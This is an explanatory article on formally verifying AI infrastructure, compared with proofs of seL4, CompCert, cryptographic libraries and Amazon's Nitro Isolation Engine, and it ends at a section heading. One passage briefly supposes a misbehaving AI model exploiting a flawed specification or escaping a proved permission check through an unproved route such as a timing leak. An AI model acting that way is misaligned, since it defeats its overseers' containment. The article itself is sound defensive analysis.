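# Formal verification of AI infrastructure, compared with conventional software

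## What a proof about software shows, and what AI infrastructure is made of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software or hardware meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. The idea took shape when Robert Floyd published a method for reasoning deductively about flowcharts in 1967 and Tony Hoare extended it to ordinary structured programs in 1969. Engineers have since applied it to operating system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and air traffic control software, but far less to AI infrastructure, the hardware and software that trains, stores and runs AI models. The chips, drivers, compilers and servers around a large language model are conventional engineering products, and most of them are tested but not formally verified.

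Much of the interest in changing this comes from security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that could protect trained models against the most capable state attackers, and reserves formal methods for the components that need the highest assurance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines how countries could check one another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. It includes formal verification among the ways to secure the machines that would do the checking, but describes it as labor-intensive and hard to apply to complex software or hardware.

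### Specification, refinement and what a proof assumes

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. The implementation is the code or circuit itself. Some specifications are much stricter than others. "The program never writes outside its own memory" is useful, but a program that does nothing satisfies it. Functional correctness is the stronger property that a program computes the result its specification defines. A sorting routine, for example, must return exactly the elements of its input, in ascending order. If the specification required only ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

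For larger systems, engineers often prove the connection by refinement, which means showing that a simpler specification allows every behaviour of the detailed implementation. A message queue, for example, can be specified as a list where new messages join at one end and old ones leave at the other. The implementation keeps the messages in a fixed block of memory, with a read index and a write index that jump back to the start when they reach the end. The refinement proof maps each state of that block to a list, then shows that every operation on the block changes the list in a way the specification allows. It follows that if the specified queue can never deliver messages out of order, the implemented queue can't either.

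Such proofs depend on invariants, conditions that hold at every point of a loop or in every reachable state. In the queue, both indices always lie inside the memory block. The engineer proves that this is true at the start and that no operation can make it false. It therefore stays true however long the program runs, so a finite proof covers an unlimited number of executions.

A proof also depends on a trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including whatever the engineers assumed and did not prove. For a proof about source code, it usually contains the compiler, the processor and the proof checker. The US National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) warns that a proof's model may misrepresent the hardware and older software around a program, or leave out details such as timing. An implementation of RSA encryption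 can be provably correct and still leak its key to an attacker who measures how long it takes to run.

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with an expected one. Developers often choose tests so that every line or branch runs at least once, yet the National Academies cite empirical studies in which deployed software often had defects in code that tests had run, but not in a way that exposed them. The expected result can also be wrong. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sign error in Hifitime, a timekeeping library used on a Moon landing mission. The error affected negative durations of more than a century, and one of the library's own tests listed the wrong answer as the expected result. An attempt to prove that converting any duration to nanoseconds and back returns the original revealed the error. Unlike proofs, however, tests run on the real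 machine with the real compiler, so they exercise things that a proof only assumes.

### A copy routine that overruns its buffer

A routine copies n bytes into a buffer, starting at position offset. Before writing, it checks that offset + n is at most the buffer's size. The offset, n and the size are all unsigned 32-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,294,967,295. If the sum exceeds that limit, it wraps around, which in effect subtracts 4,294,967,296 from it.

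Suppose the buffer holds 1,024 bytes and a caller passes an offset of 4,294,967,290 with n = 10. The true sum is 4,294,967,300, which wraps to 4. Since 4 is less than 1,024, the check passes, and the routine starts writing almost four gigabytes beyond the start of the buffer. On a machine with 32-bit addresses, the address wraps too, so the first six bytes instead land just before the buffer, where the program may well keep other data.

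Ordinary tests miss this. A careful developer might try offset 0 with n = 1,024, which the routine should accept, then offset 1,000 with n = 24 (accept) and n = 25 (reject). The routine handles all three correctly, and together they cover every line and both outcomes of the check. Random inputs do only somewhat better. For any given offset, just 1,025 of the 4.3 billion possible values of n produce a wrapped sum between 0 and 1,024, so about one random pair in 4.2 million gets past the check. Even then, the test can miss the bug, because a stray memory access does not always crash the program. The tutorial for Kani, a verification tool for the programming language Rust, has a function that can read one element past the end of an array. Randomly generated tests of the function pass, but Kani reports the bad access and gives a trace with inputs that cause it, such as an array of 2,464 elements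 and an index of 2,463, to which the faulty code adds one.

To prove the copy routine safe, one has to establish the following for all values of the three numbers:

if (offset + n) mod 2³² ≤ size, then offset + n ≤ size.

The left side is the check as the machine performs it, and the right side is what memory safety requires. A solver looks for values that make the left side true and the right side false. If none exist, the claim is a theorem. Here they do exist, so the proof fails and the solver returns a case such as the one above. The developer can then replace the check with two checks, n ≤ size and offset ≤ size − n. The first guarantees that the subtraction cannot drop below zero and wrap. Adding n to both sides of the second gives offset + n ≤ size. The proof now succeeds for all 2⁹⁶ combinations of inputs, which is far more than anyone could test.

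All of this depends on the proof doing arithmetic the way the machine does. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a binary search that the programmer Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in a well-known textbook. It computed a midpoint as (low + high) / 2, which is right for mathematical integers but wrong for 32-bit integers once an array reaches about a billion elements. Nobody noticed for two decades, and Bloch himself had put the same bug into Java's standard library.

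AI software has similar bugs. In llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models, the code that loads a model's vocabulary converted the length of each token to a signed 32-bit number before checking that it would fit. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-49847 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a very large length could pass the check, and the program then copied the full original amount, so a malicious model file could overwrite memory. A length of 2,147,483,648, for example, becomes negative as a signed 32-bit number, and a negative length always passes the check. NIST's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail* (2025) records an integer overflow in the same program's model-file loader. The developers fixed it but missed some places, and NIST's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* describes how an attacker could still write at least 528 bytes past the end of a buffer. A memory-safety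 proof of the whole loader would have had to cover those places too, because the proof fails if even one memory access is unproved.

### Three ways of working

Model checking is the most automated method. The tool exhaustively explores a program's possible behaviours, often up to some limit, and the person writes only a short harness that describes the permitted inputs and the property to check. Kani's *Getting started* page lists three possible outcomes: the tool proves the property, disproves it with a counterexample, or runs out of resources. Delmas and colleagues report one case in which random testing ran Amazon's implementation of a network protocol 16,777,216 times without a failure, while Kani found a failing assertion in 20 seconds. The fault occurred near the point where the encoding of a length grows from one byte to two, which random inputs rarely reach.

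Running out of resources is a real risk, however. The same team tried Kani on a function that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers by Euclid's algorithm. The loop never needs more than 93 rounds, so Kani can copy the loop body 94 times and translate the result into one logical formula. The formula was so large that the solver had no answer after an hour. Donaldson (2026), an Imperial College computer scientist who has worked on both verification and testing, says the underlying problem is that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. People also have to get the harness right. If no input can satisfy its assumptions, every property holds trivially.

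A second approach requires more work from the programmer, who annotates the code with preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants. The tool turns these into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied. *Proving Absence of Overflow*, from the guide to Verus, another Rust verifier, describes a function that adds two 64-bit numbers. The function fails verification because the sum might overflow, and passes once a precondition limits both numbers to less than a million. Whoever calls the function must then prove that their numbers are that small.

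Kani also accepts such annotations, and they made the divisor function tractable. Delmas and colleagues wrote a loop invariant stating that the current pair of numbers always has the same common divisors as the original pair. This is true before the first round, and each round replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a mod b), which leaves the common divisors unchanged, so checking one general round covers all 93. Verification took 0.54 seconds. But the only postcondition Kani proved was that the result is positive. The full claim, that the result divides both inputs, follows from the invariant, but the solver could not derive it by itself. SMT solvers are also unpredictable. Donaldson notes that renaming a variable can make a working proof fail or time out, and he cites Amazon engineers whose deployments were delayed by such failures.

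With a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean, a person writes out the argument and the program checks each step. This is the most flexible approach, because the argument can be as intricate as necessary, and researchers used it to verify the seL4 operating system kernel and the CompCert compiler. It has also been the most laborious. Donaldson says it is never clear how close a proof is to completion, because a minor lemma may turn out to need extra machinery, which then has to be added to every theorem that depends on it. AI is quickly reducing this labor. He says language models' ability to write formal proofs improved sharply in late 2025. Nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it.

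### The parts of AI infrastructure

A request to a language model passes through several layers of hardware and software, most of them from different suppliers. From the bottom up, they are:

- The accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a GPU or a TPU, and its firmware is the built-in software that starts and manages it. A fault can produce wrong numbers without any warning, and compromised firmware could expose whatever the chip is processing. NVIDIA already writes some of its GPU firmware in SPARK, a language designed for proof, according to the National Academies.
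- The driver lets the operating system hand work to the accelerator. Bugs here can freeze a machine or leak data between programs. Donaldson's group found graphics bugs that did both, including one that let a malicious web page on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs.
- The hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart, on top of or alongside a host operating system. If the separation fails, one cloud customer could read or alter another's data, model weights included.
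- GPU kernels are functions that thousands of GPU threads run at once (they have nothing to do with operating system kernels). In a data race, two threads touch the same memory location without any ordering between them and at least one of them writes, so that results can vary from run to run.
- The framework, for example PyTorch, lets developers describe a model in compact code, and the compiler turns that description into instructions for the accelerator. A compiler error means the chip computes something other than what the developers wrote, with nothing wrong in their source code.
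- Communication software moves partial results between accelerators when a model is too large for one chip. If one chip waits for a message that never arrives, a whole training run can stall. A contribution that goes missing or counts twice spoils the result more quietly.
- The inference server receives requests, runs the model and returns its output. Donaldson is most concerned about denial of service and about leaks between customers whose queries share a GPU.
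- Other services hold the encryption keys, the stored weights and the permissions. A mistake in them can hand a model to a thief while everything else works perfectly. The National Academies give the example of a painstakingly evaluated cryptographic library inside a service that handles its keys carelessly.

A proof about one of these parts normally assumes that the parts beneath it work correctly. When Donaldson gave talks about verifying GPU kernels, people often asked him whether they could trust the GPU compiler. His group later tested compilers for OpenCL, a language for GPU programs, and found more than 50 bugs, most of them in commercial products.

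### Verifying the infrastructure and verifying the network

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces, rather than in any of the components above, and proving something about the weights is a separate task. An inference server has a fairly clean specification, as Donaldson observes, because the computation of the next token is a well-defined mathematical function of the weights and the preceding text. One can try to prove that the server computes this function, but the proof would hold equally for a harmless model and a dangerous one. Verifying the network means proving that the function itself behaves well, for instance that a model never helps anyone build a weapon.

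Some researchers who apply formal methods to AI security consider this second aim a dead end. One reason is that nobody knows how to write "harmless" or "honest" as a logical formula, and a system pushed hard to satisfy an imperfect formula would tend to exploit the gap between the formula and its purpose. The other reason is the amount of computation required. Even for toy transformers on toy problems, the computation needed for one kind of proof grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's internal width, so doubling the width required almost eight times as much. The formal-methods company Galois also holds that most machine-learning models "simply do not lend themselves to formal verification", although its *Formal methods + AI* calls for research to change that. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues are more hopeful in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* and argue for combining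 several formal techniques.

Infrastructure proofs can still constrain a badly behaved model. If engineers prove that a permission check works for every possible request, it also works for requests the model generates. This guarantee depends on the hardware behaving as assumed and on the model finding no route that the proof left out, such as a timing leak.

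## What has been proved of conventional software, and what it cost

The best-documented proof of a large piece of systems software is for seL4, an operating system kernel from the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a single bug in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which handles little more than memory, threads, permissions and messages between programs, and leaves device drivers to ordinary programs outside it. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The team finished the proof on July 29, 2009, according to the project's own history.

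### The seL4 proof, from specification to machine code

*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each system call does, in 4,900 lines written for the proof assistant Isabelle. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms and runs to 13,000 lines. The team wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it automatically into this second specification. The third level is the C code, which programmers then wrote by hand so that they could tune it for speed.

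The scheduler, for example, chooses which thread to run next. The abstract specification lets it choose any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. The executable specification keeps a queue for each priority, searches from the highest priority downward and takes the first ready thread. The C code does the same search with pointers and linked lists. If threads X (priority 5) and Y (priority 3) are ready while Z is waiting for a message, the abstract specification permits X, Y or the idle thread. The executable specification permits only X, which is one of those three, so this step respects the abstract specification.

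To prove this for every step, the team defined a relation R that holds when a detailed state and an abstract state represent the same situation. They then showed the following:

if R(s, σ) holds and the detailed kernel can move from s to s′, then the abstract kernel can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

If this is true of each step, it is true of any sequence of steps. The steps include those of user programs, which the model allows to make any change to memory they can access, so the proof covers malicious programs too. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash, enter an infinite loop or be compromised by a buffer overflow.

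Most of the work went into proving invariants, which took 80 percent of the effort in the first refinement, from abstract to executable specification. The team proved more than 150 of them. For example, the scheduler's queues duplicate information that the kernel stores with each thread, and a ready thread missing from its queue might never run. The team therefore had to prove that every operation keeps the queues correct, even operations unrelated to scheduling, because one stray pointer could corrupt a queue.

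The abstract specification is weaker than it may look, though. A kernel that always chose the idle thread would satisfy its scheduling rule, and only the executable specification excludes such a kernel.

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler worked correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how they removed that assumption. One tool translates the compiled machine code into logical functions, using a detailed model of the ARM processor, and another translates the C code. Both translations are converted into graphs of the same form, and SMT solvers check that each function's machine code does what its C code does. For a loop, the checker looks for points where the two versions run in step and uses induction over its iterations.

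With the GCC compiler at a moderate optimization level, this method worked for all the functions in the original proof except those that use special hardware instructions, which the ARM model lacked. At the higher level that developers normally use for seL4, 214 of 266 functions passed. System calls are typically 15 to 25 percent slower at the moderate level. The team later extended the method to the 64-bit RISC-V processor design.

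In 2014 the proof still assumed that the hardware, the handwritten assembly code, the cache management and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. It also covered only a kernel running on a single processor core. Proofs about parallel programs are much harder, and the team deliberately left them for later.

The team proved separately that one program cannot tamper with another, since functional correctness alone does not guarantee this. They proved it for the abstract specification, and the refinement proof extended the result to the C code. They estimate that this took at most a tenth of the effort of a direct proof about the C code.

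Confidentiality was harder to prove, because refinement does not automatically preserve it. If a specification lets the scheduler choose either of two threads, an implementation could choose according to a secret bit and still satisfy the specification. Another program could then read the bit from the order in which the threads run. The team therefore had to remove such choices from the abstract specification and change the scheduler. The proof still does not cover leaks through the processor's cache.

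Klein and colleagues give the following figures for effort, some of them careful counts and others estimates:

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Proof from C to machine code | 2 |
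| Proof that programs cannot exceed their authority or tamper with others | 0.6 |
| Proof of confidentiality, including changes to the specification | 3.4 |

The correctness proof for the C code took about 20 person-years, nine times the effort of writing the kernel. The team expected the proof of a similar kernel to take only 6 person-years, since the tools now existed. They estimated that the kernel and its original proof cost $362 per line of code, and that a repeat would cost $127. The industry's rule of thumb for a high grade of security certification, which demands less than seL4's proof, was $1,000 per line. The $127 figure is a forecast and assumes that the people doing the work already know the method.

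Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof uncovered another 144. Most came from typos, misread specifications or incomplete updates. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one part of the code checked for zero. Many of these bugs could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

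Verification slowed the seL4 kernel only slightly. In 2014, a message between two programs took 227 processor cycles on its verified path, against 206 on a comparable unverified kernel with handwritten assembly code. DornerWorks, Collins Aerospace and Boeing have used seL4, according to the National Academies, and the kernel's proofs have grown to well over a million lines.

### A compiler that preserves meaning

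CompCert, which the French institute INRIA first released in 2005, compiles a large subset of C into assembly code. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), defines correctness through a program's observable behaviour: whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, together with its inputs and outputs along the way. "Going wrong" means doing something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem for a source program S and compiled code C is:

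if the compiler accepts S and produces C, and S runs with behaviour B without going wrong, then C also runs with behaviour B.

CompCert's correctness theorem guarantees nothing about the compiled code if the source program contains an undefined operation. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so developers still need tests to find out whether CompCert compiles the programs they care about.

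CompCert compiles a program in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages. One pass, for example, assigns variables to hardware registers, and it must never put two values in the same register while the program still needs both. If each pass preserves the program's behaviour, the whole chain does too, so the passes can be proved separately. For some optimizations, Leroy's group used translation validation instead. An unproved program transforms the code, and a proved checker rejects the result unless it can confirm that it matches the original. This saves proof work whenever checking an answer is simpler than computing it.

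The first version's proof did not cover the parser, the assembler or the linker. Other researchers have since verified parts of the front end.

Donaldson counts 42,000 lines in the 2009 version of CompCert, of which about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages involved and 32,000 are the correctness proof. That is about five lines of proof per line of compiler, compared with more than twenty per line of C for seL4. The comparison is rough. Leroy wrote most of CompCert in the functional language of the proof assistant Rocq, and code in that language is probably much easier to reason about than C code full of pointers.

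*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the initial effort to build and verify CompCert, a C compiler, at about 3 person-years. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) gives 4 person-years and 50,000 lines, and the lecture slides *Formal Verification of Compilers* give 6 person-years and about 100,000 lines by 2018. Airbus and a few other companies use the compiler.

### Cryptography and permissions

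Cryptographic code suits formal verification because each algorithm already has a short mathematical definition. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft and INRIA started Project Everest, later joined by Carnegie Mellon University, to build verified components for HTTPS, the protocol behind secure websites. HACL*, the project's cryptographic library, comes with proofs that the code accesses only the memory it should and computes the right function. Its developers also prove that neither the order of instructions nor the memory addresses the code accesses depend on secret keys, which removes a common source of timing leaks.

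The researchers write such code in F*, a language that sends most proof obligations to an SMT solver, and then compile it to readable C. According to the National Academies, the readable C helped persuade product teams to adopt the code, because they could review it and keep their usual compilers and debuggers. Firefox, the Linux kernel and the WireGuard VPN use the project's cryptography, which runs about as fast as popular unverified code and sometimes faster. EverParse, an offshoot, generates verified parsers, which are programs that interpret incoming data. Microsoft uses these parsers in the part of its Hyper-V virtualization software that routes network packets between virtual machines.

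Amazon had no published standard against which to verify its authorization engine, which decides whether a request may access a customer's data or machines in its cloud. Customers had written policies for the existing engine, so the replacement had to allow and deny the same requests, and the team had to specify the behaviour of a live system. They decided in 2019 that the engine needed more assurance and deployed the verified version in early 2024. It serves more than 200 cloud services and handles over a billion requests per second. The engineers wrote and proved it in Dafny, another language that relies on SMT solvers, and a tool translates the result into readable Java.

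The new engine is three times as fast as the old one. Its developers also argue that proofs speed up later changes, because they can prove that optimized code still meets the same specification before any customer depends on it. According to the National Academies, this argument has convinced managers more readily than assurance alone, because a company can measure speed but struggles to quantify bugs that never occurred.

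Amazon chose a less laborious method for Cedar, a language in which application developers write their own access rules. Its engineers proved properties of a model written in the proof assistant Lean, for instance that a rule forbidding access always overrides one permitting it. Nobody proved that the production code, which is in Rust, matches the model, but the engineers test this by feeding random inputs to both and comparing the answers. Such testing is weaker evidence than a refinement proof, but it lets the engineers write ordinary, fast Rust. Cedar's developers reported in 2024 that the proofs had exposed four bugs and random testing 21 more.

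### How verified software has fared under attack and testing

The best evidence that proofs remove bugs in practice comes from *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). The researchers built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and compiled each program with several compilers. If the compiled versions gave different results, at least one compiler was wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

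In CompCert, the researchers found only a handful of bugs, all in the unverified front end. After six years of processor time, they had found no program that the development version of early 2011 compiled incorrectly. CompCert optimizes less than compilers such as GCC, which leaves less room for mistakes, but it was the only compiler they tested in which they found no bugs in the middle stages. The National Academies wrote in 2025 that nobody had ever found a bug in its verified parts. Regehr, who co-wrote the study, adds that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether its formal definitions of C and of the processor are right, which is one reason to keep testing it.

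The US defense research agency DARPA tested verified software against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program, or HACMS. Researchers built a quadcopter on seL4, and it withstood attacks by a red team of hired professional hackers. In later trials on an unmanned helicopter, the attackers started with control of one of the virtual machines on board and still could not reach the flight controls. A failed attack proves much less than a theorem, since a better team might have succeeded, but the red team could attack anything, including what the proofs had assumed.

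Verified systems tend to fail where those assumptions are wrong. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. Most of the bugs were in the unproved code that connected the verified part to the network, the disk or the operating system, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

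### Four problems of scale

Proofs are scarce despite working this well. Donaldson attributes the shortage to four problems of scale: the length of proofs, the limits of automated algorithms, the tools needed for real programming languages and the size of the teams. He describes these problems as they stood before the recent advances in AI.

The length of a proof seems to grow with the square of the length of the statement it proves, according to a study of seL4 and other large Isabelle projects that Donaldson cites. A statement twice as long would need about four times as much proof. Changes to the code add to the work. After finishing their first refinement, Klein and colleagues added reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions to answer a message. The kernel creates these on the fly and deletes them after use, but the existing proof relied on tight conditions for creating and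 deleting permissions. The change affected less than 5 percent of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort. Adding a system call that bundled several existing ones was easier. It took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove.

Automated tools avoid much of this writing, but they are limited by the number of possible states. Some save time by treating states as one case when they differ only in which interchangeable component is which. This can reduce the number of states by a factor of up to 3.6 million (the number of ways to order ten things) for ten identical machines that are all connected to one another, but by a factor of only about ten for ten machines in a ring.

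The unpredictability of SMT solvers delayed deployments at Amazon. It comes partly from how solvers handle general claims. To use a claim about all elements of an array, for example, a solver must choose particular elements to try. It chooses them with heuristics that depend on the form of the formula, so even a rewording that doesn't change the formula's meaning can lead to the wrong choices. For Amazon's authorization engine, the problem grew with the amount of code.

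Tools must also handle languages as programmers use them. The makers of Coverity, a commercial bug finder, found that just reading the many dialects of C that their customers' compilers accepted was a major obstacle. The seL4 team kept this problem small by barring its programmers from using goto statements, calling functions through pointers or taking the address of a local variable, rules that few existing programs follow.

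Finally, few people can do the work. Most of the developers behind the National Academies' examples had a doctorate in a related field or were earning one. Proof work is also hard to divide into the small, independent tasks of ordinary software development, because a minor change to the code can require a large change to the proof. The seL4 team divided the work, but only after structuring the proof for that purpose. AI may make the shortage of experts less limiting. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes an agent that wrote a 7,800-line compiler proof in about four days.

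### The 1979 objection

Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis foresaw several of these troubles in 1979, in a well-known attack on the idea of program verification. They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read its proof, discuss it and use it in their own work, and that nobody would do this for the long, tedious proof of a program. They also held that real software changes constantly and that there was "no reason to believe" a modified program would be easier to verify than the original.

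The evidence at the time supported them. After 5 person-years, a UCLA project to verify a secure version of Unix had completed 90 percent of its specification but only 20 percent of its proofs. The simplifications the proofs required also made the kernel about ten times slower.

The argument about readers no longer holds up well. Nobody reads all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, but Isabelle checks every step and can export the proof for a small independent program to check again. The old worry still applies to the specification, which is much shorter. People have to read it themselves, because a machine cannot check whether they specified what they wanted. As for compilers, a 2019 post on Lipton's own blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, repeated the Csmith researchers' praise of CompCert.

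The three were partly right about change. Re-verification after the reply capabilities took far more effort than the amount of new code would suggest, but far less than starting again. Even when the seL4 team added interrupts, page tables and address spaces, which enlarged the Haskell prototype by 37 percent, re-verification took about a third of the time they had already spent. Amazon's engineers value their proofs precisely because the software changes. The objection is still strongest against old, sprawling programs. The three described production software as a mass of patches and "glue, spit and polish", and none of the projects above proved a program of that kind correct as it stood, since even Amazon, which came closest, wrote a new engine.

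### What the successful projects have in common

Most verified programs have only thousands of lines of code, though size is less of an obstacle when the language is restricted and the problem is suitable. The main exception is iFACTS, a system for British air traffic controllers, with 250,000 lines. Its developers proved that it never fails with a runtime error, stays within its memory and functions correctly. They wrote it in SPARK, which at the time had no pointers or dynamic memory allocation, so they had to set limits in advance, such as the maximum number of aircraft. A prover could then prove more than 150,000 separate conditions automatically in about three hours.

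The interfaces of these programs also change slowly. A C compiler or an encryption routine follows a published standard, and seL4 in 2014 had only six system calls, although there were many operations behind them. Internal improvements then leave the specification unchanged, and the proof needs only local repairs. Stable interfaces also tend to have clear specifications. AES encryption, for example, is easier to define than a pleasant user interface. Amazon's engine had no standard to follow, but it had a precise requirement that existing policies keep producing the same results.

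The teams also designed their code for proof from the beginning. seL4 keeps device drivers out of the kernel and runs with interrupts mostly switched off, checking for them only at a few chosen points. The proof therefore doesn't have to cover an interruption after every instruction, but the system responds more slowly to some events. Code outside the kernel also decides how to allocate memory, so the team had to prove only that the mechanism works, not that programs use it sensibly. Such choices are easy to make before a program is written, but adding them later usually means rewriting it. Amazon followed the same approach with the Nitro Isolation Engine, a new and deliberately small component that keeps its cloud customers' virtual machines apart.

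## Verified hypervisors, and the accelerators their proofs do not cover

Amazon now has a machine-checked proof that, on some of its cloud servers with ordinary processors, customers' virtual machines cannot access one another's memory. Much less has been proved about accelerators, which run most AI computation and have their own memory, firmware and connections.

### Two stages of address translation

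Programs normally use virtual addresses. The processor looks up the matching real memory addresses in a page table, which the operating system maintains. Each entry covers one page, typically a block of 4,096 bytes.

On a server with virtual machines, the lookup has a second stage. The operating system inside a virtual machine (the guest) controls the first stage, which produces "physical" addresses that are not the real ones. The processor looks these up in another table, which the hypervisor controls. Suppose virtual machines A and B each use page 1 of their own "physical" memory. The hypervisor's table for A maps page 1 to real page 20, and its table for B maps page 1 to real page 50. A's operating system can write anything into its own first-stage table, but it cannot reach real page 50, because no entry in the hypervisor's table for A maps to that page.

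A single wrong entry in a second-stage table can break the separation. If a bug puts page 50 into A's table, A can read and change B's data without causing a crash. A hypervisor proof therefore needs the invariant that a real page never appears in the tables of two virtual machines unless they have agreed to share it. The hypervisor must also erase a page before passing it from one machine to another, and hide a machine's register contents before another machine runs on the same processor.

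### The Nitro Isolation Engine

A separation kernel is minimal system software that divides a computer into isolated compartments. John Rushby coined the term in 1981. Other software determines which virtual machines run and how much memory each one gets, while the separation kernel only keeps the compartments isolated when those decisions are carried out. This makes it much simpler than a full operating system kernel.

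From 2017, Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor enforced the isolation between customers, but it also contained device drivers, business logic and features specific to Amazon's cloud, and its developers had not designed it for proof. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes how engineers moved the isolation logic into a new component written in Rust, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which runs beneath the hypervisor and controls the second-stage tables. The hypervisor still creates virtual machines, allocates resources and schedules work, but it can access customers' memory or registers only by calling the engine, which checks each request first. A bug in the hypervisor could still stop a customer's machine from running, but it should no longer expose the customer's data.

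Amazon announced the engine in December 2025. It became generally available with the first cloud servers based on Amazon's Graviton5 processor. *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut in new M9g and M9gd* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the launch on June 10, 2026.

The engineers wrote the engine in μRust, a restricted part of Rust whose meaning they defined in the proof assistant Isabelle. Each operation has a contract with a precondition and a postcondition. The proof shows that from every state that satisfies the precondition, the operation finishes in a state that satisfies the postcondition. This establishes functional correctness and rules out memory errors, such as buffer overflows, and run-time errors that would halt the engine.

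One contract covers a virtual processor that requests to be turned on. The processor must already be on to make this request, so the engine has to return the error code AlreadyOn and leave everything else unchanged. The engineers write such contracts in separation logic, which was designed for programs that manipulate memory through pointers. To check the code against a contract, they compute the code's weakest precondition, the least restrictive condition under which it is guaranteed to succeed. For the expression x + y, this condition is that the sum does not overflow. They then prove that the contract's precondition implies the weakest precondition.

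The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines when *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced the work to other researchers, and 330,000 at the launch six months later. That is comparable in size to the original seL4 proof. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, an article on the project's proof assistant, an off-the-shelf laptop could check a quarter of a million lines in half an hour. The team verified the engine's locks and other synchronization code separately, using Verus and Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) also describes Amazon's use of Verus for key components of the engine.

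The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan's announcement described functional correctness for all operations, but later descriptions are narrower. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi says the proof covers only the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who worked on the proof, say it also covers power management for guests, various utility calls and part of memory-fault handling. They list the virtual interrupt controller and PCI device management as future work. The lack of PCI coverage matters most for AI, because PCI is the standard connection between servers and GPUs.

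Saidi also notes that the proofs assume a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. At launch, Amazon had published its general proof tools but had not yet let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs, though it planned to. Outsiders therefore had to rely on Amazon's account of what its engineers had proved.

### Noninterference

Correct page tables do not guarantee confidentiality, because secrets can leak by other routes. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes an earlier proof about an idealized hypervisor. It showed that no operating system can read or modify another's memory, and that each system's behaviour is independent of the state of the others, which researchers usually express as noninterference.

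Let V(σ, v) stand for everything that virtual machine v can observe when the whole system is in state σ, such as the contents of its own memory and registers. Noninterference then requires the following:

if V(σ₁, v) = V(σ₂, v), and a step by another machine leads from σ₁ to σ₁′ and from σ₂ to σ₂′, then V(σ₁′, v) = V(σ₂′, v).

In words, if two states look the same to v, they still look the same to v after any step taken by another machine. Suppose σ₁ and σ₂ differ only in a password that machine A has in memory. If nothing A does can make the two states look different to v, v cannot learn the password from A's steps. The full proof also needs a matching condition for v's own steps, since v might try to extract the password. As with refinement, proving both conditions for single steps covers any sequence of steps.

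Amazon Science illustrates a violation with two simple computers, each with one public and one private register. Both public registers contain 0, but the private register contains 0 in the first computer and 1 in the second. An observer who sees only the public registers cannot tell the computers apart. Both computers then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register contains 1. The first computer's public register still contains 0, but the second's now contains 1, so the observer can work out the private value. A check that looked only for direct copies would miss this leak, because the program never copies the private value.

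A strict version of noninterference would forbid a virtual machine from sending anything. Even an encrypted message depends on the private data inside it, so two states with different data would produce different messages. The proofs therefore exempt information that a virtual machine releases deliberately. Amazon's theorem permits certain declared flows out of a virtual machine and excludes all others.

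Integrity is the corresponding guarantee against tampering. For the Nitro Isolation Engine, the theorem is that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other machine unchanged.

### Retrofitting an existing hypervisor

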